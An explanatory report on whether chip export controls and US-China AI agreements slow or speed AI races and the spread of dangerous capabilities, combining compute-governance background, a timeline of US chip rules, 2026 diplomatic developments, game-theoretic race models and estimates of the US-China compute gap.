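# Whether compute controls and international AI agreements slow or speed AI races and the spread of dangerous capabilities

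## Compute controls, AI agreements and the two risks in question

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can influence who develops advanced AI, and how, through compute governance, meaning rules about chips, data centres or training runs. They can also seek agreements with other governments about what each side will build, test, disclose or leave alone. The United States has relied mostly on export controls, which are laws that ban or require a licence for selling chips, chip-making machines and related technology abroad. In 2026 it also opened talks on AI with China, its main rival in the field.

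Supporters of compute controls and international AI agreements expect them to slow a dangerous race and keep powerful systems out of the wrong hands. Critics expect some of the same measures to provoke rivals and push them to build their own chips, to spread capable models, and to make a later race faster. The two sides disagree partly about facts, and partly because they have different dangers in mind or compare the same policy with different alternatives.

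### Training a model and running it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data is the material a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as code, that set the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the processing power that runs those procedures. People supply the skill to combine all three.

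Training is the stage at which a model learns. The developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For language models a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text. Training it requires about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the developer needs roughly 35,000 chips for 100 days.

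Running the finished model takes far less compute per token than training it, about two operations per parameter. On the same assumptions, the 35,000 chips could produce about 7 million tokens a second, enough for 70,000 copies of the model each producing 100 tokens a second. Real systems produce fewer because moving data in and out of memory slows them down, but the order of magnitude matters for policy because a government that limits a developer's chips limits both the size of the model the developer can train and the number of copies it can run.

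The two stages overlap more than this sketch suggests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the better attempts, so a good deal of training consists of running the model. A rule about training runs also does little to restrict someone who already has the trained model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its users need only enough chips to run it.

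### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Data sets, algorithms and trained models are information, so people can copy them without taking anything from the original holder and send the copies across borders over an ordinary network connection. A chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on this difference and name four properties of compute.

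Compute is detectable because large-scale training requires thousands of chips in one place, which draw a lot of power. The 35,000 chips in the example would need about 50 megawatts, including cooling, which is hard to hide from a utility company or a satellite.

Compute is excludable because sellers can refuse to deliver chips and data centre operators can refuse to rent them out. A developer that has published an algorithm has no comparable way to stop a particular person from reading it.

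Compute can be measured. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most training the company could have done with them. Nobody has an equally simple measure for the quality of a data set or an idea.

A small number of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. A government that secures the cooperation of a few companies can therefore affect the supply of chips worldwide.

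These properties hold best for very large systems. Sastry and colleagues list the main ways in which controls can fail, starting with progress in algorithms and hardware. If the number of operations needed for the same training halves each year, a model that required 10²⁶ operations needs a quarter of that two years later, and a rule with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ no longer applies to it. Some narrow models with dangerous uses never needed much compute. Buyers can smuggle chips or find a way round the rules. A country that loses access can also build its own supply chain, so controls that rely on the supply chain being concentrated may make it less concentrated.

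### The tools of compute governance

Four kinds of measure come up most often.

- Export controls forbid or license sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular countries or buyers. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent placed in the second tier of the American company Nvidia's range, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
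- Reporting thresholds oblige developers or cloud companies to notify a government when a training run exceeds a set number of operations. They give officials information and leave the run itself alone.
- Checks on cloud customers require companies that rent out computing power to establish who is renting it. Without them, a buyer who cannot import chips can use the same chips from a distance.
- Mechanisms built into chips would enforce a rule in the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips can work together, remote enforcement, and designs under which a risky training run needs the consent of several parties.

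Unlike the other controls, export controls divide countries into those that may buy and those that may not, which matters for rivalry between states. A reporting threshold can apply equally to every developer in a country, and an international threshold could apply equally to every country.

The tools also vary in how ready they are. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, governments already used export controls, while some other ideas still needed fundamental research. The nineteen authors disagreed widely about which measures, if any, would be desirable. They saw risks to privacy and commercial secrets, and a danger that control over compute could concentrate power. They also noted that compute policy can expand access, for instance when a government pays for researchers' computing time.

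### The kinds of agreement

The least demanding agreement is an incident channel, through which governments warn each other about accidents or misuse without restricting what either side builds. Under shared norms, which go a step further, governments declare how they will behave, for example that a person will authorise any use of force, but usually face no penalty for breaking the promise. A cap sets an upper limit, such as a maximum amount of compute for a single training run. A pause temporarily stops development beyond a given point.

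A government that accepts a cap or pause gives up something its rival might secretly keep. Caps and pauses therefore depend on verification, which lets each party check that the others comply, and on enough warning of a breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development. If chip factories keep running during a pause, the chips also accumulate into an overhang, unused capacity that allows rapid progress once the pause ends. Proposed treaties include inspections and limits on chips to address these problems, but no such treaty was in force between the United States and China in December 2026.

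### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments decided at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and when it ended the two sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

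*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November.

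Neither text explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. These gaps could matter if, for example, an AI agent developed in one country broke into a hospital network in the other. Officials would want to know within hours whether anyone had ordered it, and the channel would help only if someone with authority answered and both sides agreed that they had to discuss the event.

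On 10 November Bessent, who led the American preparations, said he expected the governments to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump, when he agreed to the alert system in September, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

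Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether their officials held the promised November session of the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

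Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In the interview, as quoted by AsiaOne, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Only the broader wording would clearly cover a drone that selects its own target. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

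On paper, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. These commitments do not oblige either government to slow a training run, limit its chips, admit inspectors or withhold a model from release. They also did not restrain American export policy. On the Monday of the Shenzhen week, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and competition over AI, and said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

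The talks may still be worth having. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Analysts in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought the working groups from the September summit could stop problems from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. These benefits would help in a crisis, but they leave each side with about as much reason to hurry as before.

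### Race risk and proliferation risk

In an AI race, each side develops AI faster, or with less care, because it fears the other will get ahead. The side with the more capable AI is the leader, and the other is the follower. Races are dangerous because they encourage haste. A developer that expects to lose its position next month has a reason to skip tests or deploy a system it does not understand. This could cause harm even if only two governments had the technology and both meant well.

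Proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. The danger comes from how many people have the technology and who they are, so it would exist even if nobody were racing to develop AI. For example, a criminal group might have a model that can find weaknesses in hospital software.

The same measure can reduce race risk while increasing proliferation risk. Suppose country A is a year ahead of country B. B's government fears it will never catch up, so it has started a crash programme and cut safety testing from six months to one. A offers B a copy of its best model if B restores the six months of testing. B accepts because the model closes the gap, and the race eases. But the model is now stored in both countries, and B's data centres are less secure. A gang that could never have broken into A's data centres steals the model from B's.

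The opposite trade-off is also possible. A could refuse to sell B any chips, which would keep the number of capable developers small, but B's government might see the refusal as an attempt to hold the country back and spend more on its programme. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel threatened and respond in kind.

Slowing a follower's progress also does not necessarily weaken the race. A follower short of chips may take longer to build each model and still release it with less testing, because it feels further behind. The lead is the number of months by which the follower's best AI trails the leader's. It can be a misleading guide to catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. A follower eight months behind might need twelve months to catch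 up if it has few chips, or only four if it gains a lot from diffusion, which covers everything it can take from the leader's work through publications, imitation, hiring or theft.

### Compared with what?

Whether a policy reduces or increases risk depends on what would have happened without it, which we can't observe. Suppose the leader in an AI race is 12 months ahead when it bans chip exports and 9 months ahead three years later. If the follower would have narrowed the gap to 4 months with free access to foreign chips, the ban preserved 5 months of the lead, even though the lead shrank. If the follower would instead have kept buying foreign chips, neglected its own industry and stayed 12 months behind, the ban shortened the lead by 3 months.

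Real evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for H200 chips while China tried to build its own. Export controls may have pushed China towards self-sufficiency, or the Chinese government may have wanted its own chips all along and used the controls as an occasion to pursue them. The shortage of orders alone can't separate these explanations, but evidence about Chinese plans before the controls, and about what buyers did whenever the rules loosened, would help.

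Companies compete for customers, and governments for military advantage, whether or not anyone restricts chips. Berkowitz noted that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, a goal that would give American developers a reason to hurry even without export controls. Blaming controls for the race therefore requires showing how much they add to it, and crediting them with slowing it requires showing that the rival did not simply redirect its effort.

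A policy's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with, which may be another policy. An incident channel looks useful compared with no contact, but much less so compared with a verified cap on training. An export control on the most advanced chips might do better than a ban on all AI chips and worse than free sale with strict customer checks. The estimate also depends on the period considered. A two-year pause may lower the risk of an accident while it lasts and raise it in the third year, when both sides switch on the chips they have stored.

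## What game theory says makes a race dangerous

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to study when AI developers will give up safety work to get ahead. The models leave out most of the real world, but they show which quantities a chip control or an agreement would have to change. A single policy can change two of these quantities in opposite directions.

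### A race in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, everyone faces a 30% chance of disaster.

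A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its hostility toward other teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with hostility 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with hostility 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

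Chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill decides most races, because a team can never gain more than one point by dropping its precautions. Risk falls as the maximum rises, and it rises with hostility. The number of teams and what they know about each other matter too. With hostility at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

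| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. A team that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning is unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams at similar levels also take risks.

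Both findings have exceptions. With hostility at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, two teams are safer knowing each other's capability (67% risk) than knowing only their own (78%). If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win.

### Two teams that know where they stand

A simple case has two teams with known capabilities. The gap is the leader's advantage in capability, not its lead in months. A gap of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

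Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can concede, which is worth (1 − hostility) × s to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − gap, which is worth almost s − gap. It concedes as long as

(1 − hostility) × s ≥ s − gap,

which simplifies to s ≤ gap ÷ hostility. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so

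leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and gap ÷ hostility.

This matches the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same rule as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

With a gap of 0.1 between leader and follower and hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.3, the follower's payoff would be 0.15 from conceding or nearly 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

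Now suppose the leader's government bans chip sales to the follower and the gap doubles to 0.2. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. But if the ban sets off a security dilemma and hostility also doubles, to 1, safety drops back to 0.2 and the risk returns to 80%. Supporters and critics of the ban would both be right, because it would slow the follower and also make it more desperate. In this model, a control reduces risk only if it widens the gap proportionally more than it raises hostility.

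An agreement could instead lower the risk by reducing hostility. If it halved hostility to 0.25 and left the gap at 0.1, the risk would be 60%, the same as after the ban with no backlash. If sharing the leader's technology under the agreement also halved the gap, the risk would go back to 80%.

Nobody knows how to measure hostility or the gap on these scales, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The rule also assumes that the leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, and so uses its whole advantage for safety. A company competing for customers might use some of that advantage to finish sooner.

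### When luck plays a part

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and define a race's decisiveness as how strongly the outcome depends on score. If two states are otherwise equal and decisiveness is 10, a state that gives up a tenth of its precautions raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. At a decisiveness of 50, the same cut raises it to 99%.

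In the newer model, two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × hostility), with a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.5, both states take full precautions at a decisiveness of 4. Safety falls to 0.4 at a decisiveness of 10 and to 0.08 at 50. Equal teams in the older model take no precautions, so a close race is much less dangerous when luck plays some part in who wins.

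Luck also affects whether information makes a race more dangerous. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In one set of simulations with high hostility, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily on the project while its scientists worked in secret. The same could happen with AI if governments became convinced that more chips reliably produce better models.

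Unverified claims can speed up a race, as the missile race of the 1950s shows. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often each mechanism operates.

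Risk also rises if the loser tests dangerous systems of its own. Each state then gains less from its own caution, because a careless rival can still cause a disaster. This scenario fits AI better than one in which only the winner launches a system, because developers on both sides train and release new models all the time.

A larger gap between the leader and the follower isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that decide when to deploy a technology they don't yet fully understand. If hostility is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But a fairly capable follower that strongly fears losing will risk deploying the technology while it is behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. Chip controls could leave a rival in that position, far enough behind that it could win only by cutting corners on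 safety.

### Would both sides rather stop?

Policy arguments are more often about whether to race at all than about how careful to be. Many people who think a race is unavoidable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when this description is right. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c for the added danger. A country that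 keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, it comes to 1.8. The payoffs then look like this for a small and a large shared cost:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
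|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 each | 7 each |
| One accelerates | 7.8 for it, 4.2 for its rival | 5.8 for it, 2.2 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 4 each |

When the cost is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When the cost is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.8 instead of the 7 it gets when both hold back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 4 by accelerating too and 2.2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

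In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the same structure a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They start from their opponents' assumption that the first state to have such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project or steal from it before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power's army would also be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overturn their own country's constitution. These risks make winning the race worth much less than it first appears.

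Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so restraint is better once q passes one ninth, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to pass 50%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

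Fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. For example, the US government might see a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers either outcome a total loss, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the technology were no safer.

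The main disagreement is about the payoff from winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2. A government that expects to keep control of its system and avoid a war might set it at 12, and would then race no matter what its rival did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that governments value relative capability above absolute safety, because defeat by a rival looks immediate and loss of control lies in the future.

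*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before mutual restraint becomes stable. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. One reader objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing may put a very high value on winning, which would raise the threshold.

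### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring the gap, luck and the choice between racing and pausing into one model of a contest for superintelligence. It has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It plays the part that hostility played above.
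- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, and it can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is the amount of luck in the result.

In this model, a state that pauses takes full precautions but can still win, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to stopping. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take this figure from surveys of AI researchers, which they describe as highly uncertain. Between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the risk is 5% instead, their formulas imply that a catastrophe would have to be almost twice as bad before two equal states could agree to pause, with a loss of 2.9 times the value of a safe win rather than 1.6 times.

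Different values of these variables produce what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Preemption, both race. When the states are equal, the winner's advantage is at its maximum and luck plays little part, Preemption holds if the cost of catastrophe is below 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9.

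States have the most reason to race when they are nearly level, because that is when cutting corners has the largest effect on who wins. Against an equal rival that pauses, a state that races raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A state with a lead of 0.3 already wins 95% of the time, and racing would raise that only to 99%, a gain hardly worth a 15% risk of catastrophe.

The follower's incentives make the effect of the gap less regular. With the cost of catastrophe at 2.5 and everything else as before, the formulas give:

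| Gap | World | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trust | 0% if both pause, 15% if both race |
| 0.1 | Preemption | 15% |
| 0.2 | Subversion | about 6% |
| 0.3 | Subversion | about 3% |

A follower that is slightly behind refuses to pause because it would probably lose a careful race, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore the follower. A chip control that opened a gap of 0.1 between two equal states would remove the chance of a mutual pause and leave them racing. A gap of 0.3 would cut the risk from 15% to 3% if the states had already been racing, but would raise it from zero to 3% if they had been about to agree on a pause.

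Roussel and colleagues think a pause may be closer than most people assume, because experts, the public and governments have grown more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern is rising, but not that any government fears losing control enough to stop.

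### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but Abraham and colleagues note that states, companies and researchers run several overlapping races. This matters for chip controls because, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team. If the two best teams are American companies a few weeks apart, a ban that slows a Chinese team in third place does not ease the pressure between them. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a governing party facing elections may make short-term choices that go against the country's long-term interest.

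The models also tend to have a single finish line, after which the winner's advantage is settled. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably let other states keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. In a version by Abraham and colleagues, countries invest over repeated rounds, and AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier there if both sides think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

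*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At moderate risk, either racing or holding back can be an equilibrium, and at high risk only holding back is. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would then prefer the slower pace once racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year, although one might still gain by racing while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

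They find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues, where knowledge usually adds to the danger, because teams in that older model choose only once. They can learn that a rival is close but can't respond later if it breaks a promise. Openness between governments is therefore more useful when they have an agreement to protect.

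Finally, most of the models assume that both sides agree on the payoffs. Suppose two equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, with one putting the loss at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does, so the more worried state, which would have paused if both did, races too. Inspections may therefore be of no use until the less worried government changes its mind about the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also for RAND, finds that risks that build up over time, including proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

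### What controls and agreements could change

Agreements can offer a follower something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, so both have a reason to keep to it. The table shows which way each kind of measure could move the main quantities.

| Quantity | Effect on race risk | Chip controls | Agreements |
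|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between leader and follower | A larger gap usually lowers risk, but a small gap can be worse than none | Raise it if the follower can't find substitutes | Lower it if the leader shares technology, or hold it steady through equal limits |
| Hostility, or the winner's advantage | Raises risk | Raise it if the follower feels under attack | Lower it if the sides share benefits or build trust |
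| Number of capable teams | Usually raises risk | Lower it, or raise it if new suppliers appear | Lower it through joint projects, or raise it through sharing |
| Knowledge of the rival's progress | Raises risk in a close, decisive race, but helps the sides keep a promise to hold back | Lower it if the follower moves to secret or domestic supply | Raise it through inspections and reporting |
| Speed gained by cutting corners | Raises risk | Lower it if chips, rather than haste, limit progress | Lower it through caps on training |
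| Belief that the rival will hold back | Lowers risk in a trust dilemma | Lower it if the control looks like part of a race | Raise it if verification works |
| Perceived cost of a disaster | Lowers risk if both sides share the view | Little direct effect | Raise it through joint testing and shared evidence |

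## How withholding chips widens the leader's lead

A chip ban widens the leader's lead only if it leaves the follower with less compute, the missing compute slows the follower's research, and the slower research puts its models further behind. Part of the effect can be lost at each step, which is why a follower with a small fraction of the leader's compute may trail by only a few months.

### From lithography machines to training runs

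A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic, fit on it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the densest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let ASML deliver one to China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that produces chips for Huawei, has to use older machines. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how SMIC still reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects.

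*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye also expect Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million compared with about 6 million.

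Huawei can make up some of the difference by building bigger chips, designing them for less precise arithmetic, and wiring 8,192 of them into one system, where Nvidia links 72. But bigger chips have more defects, and distant chips in a large system exchange data more slowly. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, though its AI chips won't have this until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, in both chip performance and the compute it produces.

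A country four years behind in chips can be less than four years behind in models, because it can concentrate the chips it has. The training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations discussed above needs 35,000 H100-class chips for 100 days. On Somala and Bye's figures, the same run would need 70,000 Ascend 950s, less than 5% of Huawei's output for the year, or about 10,000 B300s, less than 0.2% of Nvidia's. A run ten times larger would use almost half of Huawei's output but less than 2% of Nvidia's.

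CSIS similarly argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough to match the largest American training runs. CSIS thought China could do this in the near term by combining smuggled, modified and Chinese-made chips, but that it would no longer be able to when a single model needed millions of them.

Developers need chips to try out ideas and serve customers as well as to train models, and a company that is short of chips has to take them from one use to supply another. This matters more now that developers use AI to write code and run experiments, because the number of copies of a model they can run now limits their research.

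### US chip rules since 2022

American rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for AI chips above set speeds, and for equipment to make advanced chips | Nvidia stopped selling the A100 and H100 to China and designed the slower-linked A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Replaced the limit on links between chips with limits on total speed and speed per unit of area | The A800 and H800 fell under the ban, and Nvidia designed the H20 |
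| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and blacklisted 140 companies | Chinese companies found it harder to make AI chips as well as buy them |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three groups of countries and capped sales to the middle group | The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply |
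| April to August 2025 | Stopped H20 sales in April, then agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue | Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again |
| January 2026 | Began to judge licences for chips up to the H200's class case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Nvidia could apply to sell a chip more than six times as fast as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and Chinese designers' access to foreign factories | Too early to tell |

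The effect of the first two rules depended heavily on what they measured. In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed only the data exchange. The 2023 rule closed that gap by measuring arithmetic speed. Nvidia then gave the H20 about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. This made the H20 poor for training models but good for running finished ones, where memory speed often matters more.

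CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, of which 2.7 million would be versions that Nvidia had modified so it could legally sell them there: 790,000 A800s and H800s, and 1.9 million H20s and a related model. The stop on H20 sales in April 2025 probably reduced the 1.9 million figure. Still, for most of the time they were in force, the export controls let China buy more than half of its AI chips from the United States. A low estimate of what the controls achieved might only mean that they were loose.

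The January 2026 change loosened the controls further, but sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship to China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers.

### How much less compute China has

CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China would have about a quarter of the two countries' total. China's chips are slower, so chip counts overstate its position. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use, which would leave China with about a seventh of the total.

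Rhodium Group also projects how policy would change the gap. If the US government cracked down on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing the H200, the gap in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. The figures for 2030 depend on Chinese factories as well:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
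| Supervised rental of American chips | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference if Chinese chip production struggles, and a much smaller one if it doesn't.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, also for Epoch AI, studied one site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips they held. They estimated that about 113,000 chips were in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites in their search were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

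China's Horinger data centre shows that CSIS was right that China could build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs when CSIS wrote. But by late 2026 Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest, had the equivalent of more than a million H100s, about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

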